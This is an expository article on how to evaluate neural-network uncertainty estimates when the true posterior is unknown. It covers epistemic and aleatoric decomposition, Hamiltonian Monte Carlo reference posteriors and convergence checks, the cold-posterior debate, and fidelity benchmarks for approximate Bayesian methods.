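# Evaluating neural-network uncertainty when the true posterior is unknown

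## Why an uncertainty estimate has no answer to be checked against

Uncertainty quantification in deep learning estimates how far a user should trust a neural network's predictions. A hospital might send the scans with the least certain predictions to a radiologist, and a laboratory might spend its labelling budget on the examples from which a network would learn most. Both uses depend on the uncertainty estimates being good, which is hard to test because ordinary datasets record the class to compare a prediction with, but not how uncertain the network should have been.

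In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) noted the lack of ground truth for uncertainty estimates and used two practical checks instead. The first was calibration, meaning whether outcomes forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The second was whether uncertainty rises on inputs unlike the training data. In *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) still listed the missing ground truth as one reason uncertainty estimation methods were little used in safety-critical applications. Researchers can now choose from more stand-ins for the ground truth. An evaluation's reference is whatever is used as the right answer for an uncertainty estimate.

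### From weights to probabilities

A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible outcomes for one input. For example, a network that classifies photographs outputs a probability for each class. These probabilities should match the true conditional distribution p*(y|x), which is how likely each outcome y is for the input x. If a certain blurred photograph could come from several animals, 70% of them dogs and the rest cats, then p*(dog|x) is 0.7.

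Ordinary training settles on one value for each of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Many other settings would fit the training data about as well and give different predictions on new inputs. The Bayesian approach keeps all of them and weights each by its plausibility. It starts from a weight prior p(w), a distribution over weight settings that the modeller chooses before seeing any data, often a bell curve centred on zero for every weight. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the labels in the training data D. Bayes' rule combines them:

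p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the model posterior, the distribution over weights given the network's own prior, its likelihood and the data. To predict, one averages the outputs of all weight settings under this distribution:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Two coins can both deserve a forecast of 50% heads for different reasons. Suppose someone has tossed one coin ten thousand times and found it fair, while the other is bent and nobody has tossed it. The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even for someone who knows the true conditional distribution. Much of the uncertainty about the bent coin is epistemic. It comes from not knowing the true conditional distribution, and tossing the coin would reduce it.

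A single predictive distribution cannot show this difference, since both coins get 0.5. Showing it requires a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over predictive distributions. The model posterior provides one, because each weight setting gives its own predictive distribution for an input. If all plausible settings output 50%, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half output 99% and the other half 1%, it is nearly all epistemic.

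For classification, the usual way to put numbers on this uses the entropy H, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is:

H[p(y|x,D)] = E_w H[p(y|x,w)] + I(y; w | x, D)

The left-hand side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which stands for total uncertainty. E_w means an average over the model posterior, so the next term is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and it counts as aleatoric. The last term, the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, counts as epistemic. It is zero when every plausible weight setting gives the same prediction. In regression each weight setting typically outputs a mean μ and a noise variance σ², and the corresponding split is

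Var[y|x,D] = E_w[σ²(x,w)] + Var_w[μ(x,w)]

Here the average predicted noise is the aleatoric part and the disagreement among the means is the epistemic part.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the entropy split is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. The same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic, depending on the model class and the features the model receives. For example, uncertainty caused by blur counts as aleatoric, and therefore irreducible, when the blurred photograph is the only input, but much of it disappears if the network also receives a sharper photograph.

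Regret relates the epistemic part to actual error. It is the expected loss of a prediction minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction for the same input, with both expectations taken under p*(y|x). In the blurred photograph example, the true probability of "dog" is 0.7, and suppose the network outputs 0.9. Under log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the network's expected loss is 1.10 bits. The best prediction, 0.7, has an expected loss of 0.88 bits, so the regret is 0.22 bits.

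Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, distinguish this realised regret, which depends on the truth, from the expected regret, which is averaged over a posterior. For a Bayesian predictor, the expected regret equals the mutual information above under log loss and the variance of the means under squared loss. The standard epistemic scores therefore estimate a quantity with a definite value, the realised regret, but computing that value requires p*(y|x).

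### The methods under test

Evaluations mostly compare the same few families of methods.

- A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starts. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and the disagreement counts as epistemic uncertainty.
- Monte Carlo dropout relies on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, interpreted dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference. Users leave the dropout on at prediction time and measure the spread over repeated passes.
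- Variational inference replaces the model posterior with a simpler distribution, often an independent bell curve for each weight, and tunes it to lie as close to the posterior as its shape permits.
- The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around one trained solution and takes its width from the curvature of the loss there. In practice it often covers only the last layer.
- Stochastic-gradient sampling adds calibrated noise to the training updates, so that the weights keep moving and the settings they pass through serve as approximate draws from the posterior.
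- Evidential networks output the parameters of a second-order distribution directly, in one pass. For classification this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over class probabilities.
- Networks with a Gaussian-process output layer end in an approximate Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that widens away from the data. The best-known version also constrains the earlier layers so that inputs far from the training data stay far away inside the network.

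These methods do not all measure the same thing. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) lists five sources of epistemic uncertainty. The model class may be unable to express the truth (approximation error), and regularisation and limited data may shift the fit systematically in one direction (estimation bias). A different training sample would have given a different network (data uncertainty), as would a different random seed (procedural uncertainty). The test inputs may also come from a different distribution than the training inputs (distributional uncertainty). For example, all members of a deep ensemble train on the same data, so their disagreement reflects only the seed.

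Uncertainty estimates can also misattribute bias to aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on a synthetic curve with one stretch that was almost free of noise but hard to learn. The ensemble fit that stretch poorly, yet its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty there was too high and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low. The experimenters could see the error only because they had defined the curve themselves. With real data, there are three separate obstacles to such a check.

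### Most inputs have one label

You can estimate a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, contrast this with ordinary supervised learning, which offers at most one observation per input. In principle, that is not enough to estimate a probability. Learning still works because models assume that similar inputs have similar probabilities, and evaluators do something related when they pool thousands of inputs to compare forecasts with frequencies. Pooling gives averages over groups of inputs but does not reveal p*(y|x) for any particular x.

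Second-order distributions are even harder to check. Bengs and colleagues tabulate what an estimate can be compared against at each level. A predicted label can be compared with the actual label, and a predictive distribution with the true distribution p*(y|x), which exists even though nobody sees it. The table's entry for a second-order distribution is blank. Estimating one from frequencies would take a sample of different true probabilities for the same input, and each input has only one.

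A single label does little to constrain an uncertainty estimate. Suppose three methods each produce a second-order distribution for a held-out photograph whose label is "dog". Let θ be the probability of "dog".

| Second-order distribution | Predicted probability of "dog" | Aleatoric part (bits) | Epistemic part (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ = 0.7 for certain | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0 |
| θ = 0.5 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
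| θ = 1 with probability 0.7, otherwise θ = 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.88 |

All three methods give the observed label a probability of 0.7, so they get the same log loss. The top row represents full knowledge of a noisy process, while the bottom row represents complete ignorance about a process with no noise. A million more photographs with one label each would not separate the methods if their average probabilities kept agreeing. A second independent label for the same photograph would begin to separate them, because they give two "dog" labels in a row probabilities of 0.49, 0.53 and 0.70.

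For ordinary predictive distributions, the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss under proper scoring rules such as log loss. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) looks for a similar rule for distributions over those probabilities and concludes that there seems to be no meaningful loss on observed labels that gives a learner the same incentive to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

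### The averaging integral is out of reach

An evaluator could settle for checking a method's fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the predictions of the model posterior. This check doesn't require knowing the truth about the world, because the prior, the likelihood and the data determine the model posterior through Bayes' rule.

The obstacle is computing the averaging integral, which has one dimension for every weight. A network with a million weights is small by current standards, but a grid with just ten values per weight would take 10^1,000,000 evaluations. The denominator p(D) in Bayes' rule is another integral over the same weights.

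Random sampling works much better than a grid in high dimensions, but it has to find the regions where the posterior is concentrated. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the posterior of a large network as having many separate peaks, with barriers of high loss between them. Common variational approximations and Monte Carlo dropout concentrate around a single peak, so they tend to understate epistemic uncertainty. The approximation alone is not enough to tell how much of the posterior it misses in a given case. The closest method to an exact answer is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a gradient-based sampling algorithm that draws from the model posterior if run long enough.

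### An exact posterior still depends on its prior

Even when a posterior can be computed exactly, it depends on the prior. A single coin toss that lands heads is a simple example. Someone who began with a flat prior over the chance of heads, Beta(1,1), now has a posterior with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.24. Someone who was already fairly sure that the coin was close to fair, with a Beta(50,50) prior worth a hundred earlier tosses split evenly, has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A third person, who suspected that the coin was heavily loaded but did not know which way, can start from Beta(0.1,0.1) and arrive at a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.19. All three applied Bayes' rule correctly, and the toss cannot settle which of them is appropriately unsure.

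A thousand tosses would bring all three close together. A large network rarely has that much data at every input, and its prior is harder to defend than an opinion about a coin, because hardly anyone has real beliefs about the value of an individual weight. Jiménez and colleagues call the choice of prior quite arbitrary in large Bayesian networks, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warn that priors of convenience can lead to unreasonable uncertainties. The choice of model also affects the estimate. Bengs and colleagues observe in their 2022 paper that a more flexible set of candidate functions raises the epistemic uncertainty even though the data have not changed.

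The likelihood is also an assumption, and it can be wrong, for instance when it treats the noise as constant but the real noise varies. Misspecification is a mismatch between a model's assumptions and the process that generated the data. When a model is misspecified, a method with poor fidelity to the exact model posterior might predict better than that posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give a reason to expect this in some cases. Bayesian averaging assumes that the truth is among the candidate functions and gradually narrows down to one of them, whereas an ensemble combines its members and can represent functions that no single member can.

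### Three meanings of "the right answer"

Much confusion about evaluation arises because people mean different things by "the right answer". For someone testing an inference algorithm, it is the model posterior. For someone who wants to know how unsure an ideal learner would be after seeing the same data, it is the reference posterior, which is computed from the prior and noise model that actually generated the task. For a user who has to live with wrong predictions, it is the true conditional distribution, so that user cares about regret.

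*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes these and shows how they can conflict. In an invented regression example of such a conflict, an input has few training points nearby. The reference posterior for the mean outcome there is centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 2, but the true mean is 13. A network predicts 13, and its own model posterior has a standard deviation of 0.5. How large is the epistemic uncertainty under squared loss?

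- By the model posterior it is 0.5² = 0.25.
- By the true conditional distribution it is 0, because the prediction is exactly right.
- By the reference posterior it is 2² + (13 − 10)² = 13, the expected regret of predicting 13 given everything the data leave open.

Wizgall and colleagues favour the last of these as the target. Their quantity adds the spread of the plausible functions to a "deployment gap", the distance between the prediction and the centre of the reference posterior. The model posterior's figure is small only because the network's assumptions are too narrow. The zero comes from luck, and nothing in the training data could have shown that the guess was correct. Their quantity therefore seems the fairest standard for a learner with limited data, though a user who wants to know how wrong the network is on this input would still prefer the zero.

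The three answers coincide under some conditions. The model posterior equals the reference posterior when the network's prior and likelihood match those of the generating process and inference is exact. As data accumulate around an input, the reference posterior approaches the true conditional distribution, and so does the model posterior if the model can express the truth. A misspecified model's posterior also narrows with more data, but around the wrong function. All three therefore agree only when the model is correct, inference is exact and data are plentiful, and hardly any epistemic uncertainty is then left to evaluate.

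Researchers also disagree about whether a reference posterior exists outside a simulation. Wizgall and colleagues assume that the world's functions come from a distribution. Bengs and colleagues argued in 2022 that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth, because it depends on the learner's assumptions and prior knowledge. Both positions make the answer depend on a prior, but they differ on whether one exists in nature. This disagreement doesn't affect simulated tasks, because the experimenter chooses the prior.

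### What researchers use instead

Every practical evaluation swaps the missing answer for something observable or computable. Wizgall and colleagues see a danger in this: without a separate target, a proxy task can turn into an implicit definition of what epistemic uncertainty should be. The substitutes in use are these:

- Long-run posterior samples, usually from HMC, stand in for the exact model posterior.
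- Consistency tests check relations that a correct posterior must satisfy, without needing a reference posterior to compare with.
- Held-out labels allow evaluators to score predictive distributions, one label at a time.
- Joint predictions, the probabilities a model assigns to combinations of several outcomes, expose differences that single labels hide.
- Simulated tasks have a known generating process, so experimenters can work out the reference posterior or the true conditional distribution.
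- Repeated human labels approximate p*(y|x) by the share of annotators who choose each class, though Gawlikowski and colleagues ask how many people that takes and how to choose them.
- Practical tasks measure whether uncertainty scores help to detect unfamiliar inputs, select examples for labelling or decide when to abstain.
- For language models, researchers mostly check whether uncertainty scores go up when answers are wrong.

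## Long-run posterior sampling as the reference

To measure the fidelity of a fast method, researchers compare it with a slower one that they have better reason to trust, usually HMC. Unlike variational inference or the Laplace approximation, HMC imposes no fixed shape on the posterior. But its samples are exact only in the limit of an infinitely long run, so researchers who use it as a reference must also judge whether the run was long enough.

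### How HMC draws its samples

HMC treats a setting of the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape with height

U(w) = −log p(D|w) − log p(w)

Low ground corresponds to high posterior probability. The intractable denominator p(D) in Bayes' rule only raises or lowers the whole landscape by a constant, so the sampler can ignore it.

1. The sampler gives the particle a random push. It draws a momentum m, which has one standard normal number for each weight.
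2. It simulates the particle's motion in many small "leapfrog" steps of size Δ. Each one updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half step: m ← m − (Δ/2)∇U(w), then w ← w + Δm, then m ← m − (Δ/2)∇U(w).
3. It accepts or rejects the end point (w′, m′). A perfect simulation would conserve the total energy H(w, m) = U(w) + ½‖m‖², but finite steps introduce an error. The sampler accepts with probability min(1, exp(H(w, m) − H(w′, m′))). If it rejects, it records the old weights again.

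For example, an end point whose energy is 0.1 too high has a 90% chance of acceptance, and one whose energy is 3 too high has a 5% chance. This test corrects for the error from finite steps, so the long-run distribution is still the model posterior.

The gradient ∇U depends on every training example, so a leapfrog step takes about as much computation as an epoch (one pass of ordinary training through the dataset). Stochastic-gradient samplers instead estimate the gradient from a small batch and usually skip the accept-reject test, but both shortcuts bias the samples.

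A sequence of iterations forms a chain. Its early positions depend on the arbitrary starting point, so researchers discard them as "burn-in". They also run several chains from different random starts, because chains that still disagree after burn-in cannot all represent the posterior.

### A reference for a modern image classifier

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on 512 TPU devices, Google's chips for machine learning. Their main example was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. To get a well-defined posterior, they had to replace batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. They also had to leave out data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images.

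The number of leapfrog steps came from the prior. On a perfectly round Gaussian landscape with standard deviation α, the particle oscillates with period 2πα. After a quarter of a period its position depends only on the random push, so the new sample is independent of the old one. A network's posterior is not a round Gaussian, but Izmailov and colleagues found that most weights vary about as much under the posterior as under the prior, and they used the same trajectory length. Their prior variance was 1/5 and their step size 10⁻⁵, which gives

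(π/2) × √(1/5) / 10⁻⁵ ≈ 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample.

Larger steps would have required less computation, but raising the step size tenfold in a test reduced the average acceptance probability from 72% to 22%.

The HMC run used three chains, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240, for 720 samples in total. Each sample took about an hour. The whole run needed as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training, while the deep ensemble of 50 networks in the same comparison needed 25,000 epochs. On ordinary test images, the HMC average had higher accuracy and log-likelihood than every baseline.

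### Have the chains converged?

The usual convergence statistic is R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Suppose there are M chains of N samples, and pick any quantity that one can compute from a sample, such as one weight or the predicted probability of "dog" for one image. Let W be the average variance of that quantity within a chain, and V the variance of the M chain means. Then

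R̂ = ((M+1)/M) × (((N−1)/N)W + V)/W − (N−1)/(MN)

If all chains explore the same distribution, V is small and R-hat is close to 1. With three chains of 240 samples, R-hat reaches 1.1, a common warning level, when V is about 8% of W. If the chain means vary as much as the samples within a chain, R-hat is about 2.3.

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for every weight and for every predicted probability on the test set. Most weights had low values, but some had very large ones, so the chains were sampling from different distributions in weight space. R-hat was much better for the predictions, falling below 1.1 for about 91% of them on CIFAR-10 and about 98% on IMDB, a benchmark of film reviews that the network classifies as positive or negative.

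The two results are compatible because many different weight settings compute the same function. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) describes several such symmetries. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. A layer of 16 units has about 21 trillion equivalent orderings. Two chains that settle in different orderings will have very poor R-hat values for their weights even if they make the same predictions on every image.

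Most users need only the predictions. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, point out that accuracy, log-likelihood and most decisions depend on the weights only through the predictive distribution. They also proved that a sufficiently wide network with two hidden layers can match any posterior predictive distribution for regression arbitrarily closely, even when the approximation treats all weights as independent. An approximation that looks crude in weight space can therefore still closely match the true posterior's predictions. It seems right, then, to judge the reference by its predictions, but on CIFAR-10 about 9% of the probabilities are still above the warning level.

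### Measuring the distance to the reference

Izmailov and colleagues used two measures of fidelity. Agreement is the share of test inputs for which a method and the HMC reference give the highest probability to the same class. Total variation compares all the probabilities. For each input it is

½ Σ_j |p_HMC(y=j|x) − p(y=j|x)|

and the score is the average over test inputs. The measures can come apart. With two classes, predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 for "dog" disagree on the class but have a total variation of only 0.02, while 0.51 and 0.99 agree on the class and have a total variation of 0.48.

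| Method | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 92.7% | 0.099 | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| Basic stochastic-gradient sampler | 91.5% | 0.110 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 86.5% | 75.4% |
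| Single trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 83.4% | 71.0% |

The deep ensemble, which many people regard as non-Bayesian, came closer to the model posterior than mean-field variational inference, an explicitly Bayesian method that treats all weights as independent. However, it did not beat the stochastic-gradient samplers in the table. One sentence in the paper says the ensemble beat the basic sampler on total variation, but the paper's figures show the opposite.

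The top row shows that two HMC estimates of the same posterior choose different classes for 6% of the images, which limits how finely the other methods can be compared. The best stochastic-gradient sampler disagrees with HMC on 7.3%, so most of that disagreement could come from the reference itself. Agreement with HMC is lower than HMC's agreement with itself by 1.3 percentage points for the best sampler, 2.5 for the ensemble and 5.3 for mean-field variational inference. The 5.3-point gap is well outside the noise, but the ensemble and the basic sampler differ by only 0.02 points, which is too little to rank them.

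A perfect method could score somewhat above 94.0%, because it would add no sampling noise of its own. Why the HMC chains disagree is also unclear. If they have too few samples, longer chains would fix the problem. If they are stuck in regions that give different predictions, the reference is biased, and a method could score lower for being closer to the true model posterior than HMC is.

Both measures compare only averaged predictions, so they also do not capture how a method splits its uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Izmailov and colleagues show test images for which individual HMC samples give the correct class probabilities ranging from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A single network that output the average of those samples would get a perfect score on such an image while representing no epistemic uncertainty.

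### Faithful methods can predict worse

The last column of the table comes from CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 16 kinds of corruption, such as added noise, at five intensities. HMC does worst in this column. Its average over hundreds of networks is no more accurate than one ordinarily trained network, and the deep ensemble is 6 points more accurate than HMC.

Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the individual samples. A typical posterior sample fits the training data less well than a network trained to a low loss. Averaging many samples more than makes up for this on clean images, but not on noisy ones. They reproduced the effect with a small network on handwritten digits. At one noise level, an ordinary network was still nearly 60% accurate, while a single HMC sample was about 20% accurate. They suggest that doing well on corrupted images may be a sign that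 an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior badly.

Higher fidelity does not always come with lower robustness, though. The single trained network is the least faithful method in the table and also one of the least robust. HMC was also better than the ensemble at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, HMC's prediction was less certain for a random house number than for a random CIFAR-10 image 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble.

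*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (Mohan and Scaife, 2024), a smaller study, also found a gap on ordinary test data. They trained a network with 232,444 weights on 584 images. HMC took 170 hours on two graphics processors, and variational inference took 40 minutes on one. Variational inference had a lower test error than HMC, 3.8% against 6.2% without data augmentation and 3.9% against 4.2% with it. The test set has only 104 galaxies, so the larger difference is two or three images and the smaller is less than one. Mohan and Scaife also used a sharpened posterior for variational inference, a common but long-disputed practice.

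### The cold-posterior dispute

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, studied what happens when one raises the posterior to a power:

p_T(w|D) ∝ (p(D|w) p(w))^(1/T)

T is a temperature. T = 1 gives the model posterior, and T < 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which is more concentrated on the weights that fit best. Setting T = 0.1 departs from Bayes' rule because it treats each training example as ten independent copies.

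Cold posteriors still predicted better. With a stochastic-gradient sampler and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy and log loss improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1 and stayed better down to 0.0001. At T = 1, the posterior average was worse than a single trained network. On the IMDB film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers on Bayesian neural networks had used cold posteriors, one of them because of a programming mistake. They asked why researchers should seek more accurate approximations if the true posterior is poor.

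They first looked for the fault in their sampler. They built small networks with one to three layers of ten units and generated the data from the prior. T = 1 must then be optimal on average, so any advantage for a cold posterior would have come from an inference error. Their sampler and HMC agreed closely, and both did best at T = 1, so they began to suspect the prior. A random network drawn from their standard normal prior tends to put nearly all images into the same few classes. Changing the variance of the prior did not remove the effect.

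Izmailov and colleagues got a different result with HMC. On IMDB, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the six temperatures they tried, which ranged from 0.03 to 10. They then reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with Wenzel and colleagues' own code and switched data augmentation on and off:

| | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
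| With augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Without augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |

Cooling the posterior hurts performance when the training data is not augmented. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, credit Kapoor and colleagues (2022) with explaining why cooling helps with augmentation. Kapoor and colleagues showed that naive augmentation undercounts the training data, which makes the likelihood too weak, so the network underfits. Cooling restores the likelihood's missing weight.

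This is good evidence that augmentation caused the effect in that experiment. But the cold posterior with augmentation still has the best result in the table, so someone who wants accurate predictions would choose it over the version that needs no cooling.

Augmentation also can't be the whole story, because Wenzel and colleagues used none on IMDB. Izmailov and colleagues reran that code too and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, where the original paper had reported 81%, so at least part of the IMDB effect may come from sampler settings. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, then produced the cold-posterior effect in three separate ways:

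- Augmentation alone was enough to cause it.
- So was artificial curation of the dataset. Laurence Aitchison had argued in 2020 that benchmark builders keep only images whose label several people agree on. If S labellers must all choose class y, the likelihood is p(y|x,w)^S, which corresponds to a temperature of about 1/S. Noci and colleagues could create the effect by simulating such filtering, but they did not find it in a real curated dataset.
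- A poor prior was the third cause. The likelihood grows with the number of training examples and the prior does not, so the prior has more influence when data are scarce. The effect became stronger on smaller subsets of the data, as one would expect if the prior were at fault.

They also cite a result by Adlam and colleagues in Gaussian-process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula. A cold posterior predicts better there too if the model assumes too much noise, so the effect can occur without inaccurate sampling.

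Later work mostly describes these causes as leading to the same problem, underfitting. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a cold-posterior effect implies underfitting. Marek and colleagues connect the underfitting to aleatoric uncertainty. The labels in CIFAR-10 are nearly free of errors, but a Bayesian network with standard priors treats them as noisy and makes unconfident predictions even on its training images. In regression the modeller can lower the assumed noise level, but the usual classification likelihood has no such setting. Marek and colleagues therefore express the belief that the labels are clean through a prior that favours confident predictions. With this prior, the posterior at T = 1 nearly matched a cold posterior.

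I think this is the most convincing resolution so far,

 because it accounts for the benefit of cooling without giving up Bayes' rule. On this reading, a cold posterior makes up for something the modeller knew and left out, such as the quality of the labels.

The dispute matters little for testing an inference algorithm, because an algorithm meant to sample from the model posterior should do so whether or not that posterior predicts well. The dispute matters more to anyone who takes fidelity to the model posterior as a sign of good uncertainty estimates. In the small networks with simulated data, the model posterior was also the reference posterior, so matching it was clearly desirable. With photographs, the posterior at T = 1 may belong to a model whose assumptions nobody believes, and a less faithful method may give uncertainty estimates that are closer to the truth.

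Temperature also complicates the fidelity scores. Marek and colleagues note that a cold posterior approaches a deep ensemble as its temperature T goes to zero. Part of the ensemble's distance from the HMC reference may therefore come from a difference in temperature, and the ensemble might score better against a colder reference.

In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) proposes judging approximations by their expected usefulness on chosen decision problems instead. He observes that the classical arguments for Bayesian inference divide reasoning into rational and irrational, and that every approximation counts as irrational, so these arguments give no reason to prefer one approximation to another. Expected usefulness gives such a reason, but we can't tell from it whether a method succeeded because of good inference or because its errors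 happened to offset a bad prior.

### How far to trust the reference

The most basic worry about HMC is that the chains may have missed part of the posterior. R-hat compares only the regions that the chains have visited, so every R-hat value could be 1 even if most of the posterior probability lay in a region that none of the three chains found. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can rule this out, and that a single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks. Many of the missed regions must be harmless copies of visited ones, differing only in the order of the hidden units, but no one knows whether all of them are.

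Agreement between chains' predictions can also mislead. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that diagnostics based on predictions can give better scores to chains that are alike, and that diagnostics based on weights are uninformative because of the symmetries among the weights. They consider better convergence tests for neural networks an open problem. Simulation-based calibration, which repeats the inference on many datasets simulated from the prior, tests a sampler without relying on agreement between chains.

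Even perfect samples would be a reference for only one model. Izmailov and colleagues' samples are for a ResNet-20 with particular activation functions, a Gaussian prior of variance 1/5 and 40,960 training images. A different architecture has a different posterior and would need its own HMC run. Izmailov and colleagues also tuned the prior variance for accuracy on validation data, so their reference depends partly on held-out labels.

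The choice of prior had little effect on accuracy on IMDB, where Gaussian, mixture-of-Gaussians and logistic priors gave 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more than the prior over weights. But models with similar accuracy can still differ in their uncertainty about individual inputs, which a reference has to get right.

Another reason to compare predictions instead of weights is that the prior can dominate the posterior in weight space. Kobialka and colleagues analyse a linear network with one input, M hidden units and one output. Its function depends only on β, the sum over hidden units of the incoming weight times the outgoing weight. For a fixed β, as M grows, the variance of each weight approaches its prior variance, and the covariance between a unit's two weights shrinks like β/M. In a large network of this kind, the distribution of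 any single weight therefore contains almost no information about the data.

### A competition in fidelity

Other researchers could reuse the HMC samples without repeating the computation. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted a competition that scored entrants on how closely their predictions matched those of an HMC reference, not on accuracy. The competition's FAQ, *Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning*, allowed data augmentation but noted that the HMC sampler had not used it, so augmentation could lower an entrant's score even if it improved accuracy.

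*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) lists the scores of the top three. MedMNIST is a collection of medical images. The UCI column covers regression and is scored by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other.

| Method | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 total variation | MedMNIST agreement | MedMNIST total variation | UCI distance |
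| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-IVON | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Multi-SWAG | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| Sequential anchored ensemble | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 | 0.116 |

The winner, Multi-IVON, is a variational method that combines several separately trained solutions. Plain mean-field variational inference was the least faithful Bayesian method in Izmailov and colleagues' comparison. Multi-IVON's win suggests that much of that weakness came from covering only one peak or from poor optimisation. The top three methods have similar image scores, and the runner-up did slightly better than the winner on MedMNIST. Without a measure of how closely separate HMC runs agree on these tasks, it is hard to tell how much room for improvement was left.

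*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) justifies its contest by arguing that if approximate inference works correctly, users can expect more reliable deployment in any number of real settings. This is plausible when the model's assumptions hold, but the results on corrupted images count against the claim when they do not, because the most faithful method there was the least accurate.

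### The case that sampling is now practical

Izmailov and colleagues never meant HMC for everyday use. Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling in general has since become practical, and that it should replace variational and Laplace approximations as the main approach to Bayesian deep learning. They favour training several networks in parallel in the ordinary way, as in a deep ensemble, and then starting a chain from each one. Sampling then takes about as long as the training did, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times longer.

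They support this with results from several recent papers:

| Network | Weights sampled | Task | Comparison method | Comparison result | Sampling result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | log-likelihood −0.30, accuracy 90% | −0.26, 91% |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Imagenette | Deep ensemble | log-likelihood −0.99, accuracy 77% | −0.77, 77% |
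| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | CIFAR-10 | Averaged weights | log loss 0.56, calibration error 0.014 | 0.31, 0.005 |
| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar text | Ordinary training | AUROC 0.80, loss on English 4.20 | 0.95, 4.40 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. On a small regression task, a single chain of 1,000 samples matched a deep ensemble of 35 networks and took less time.

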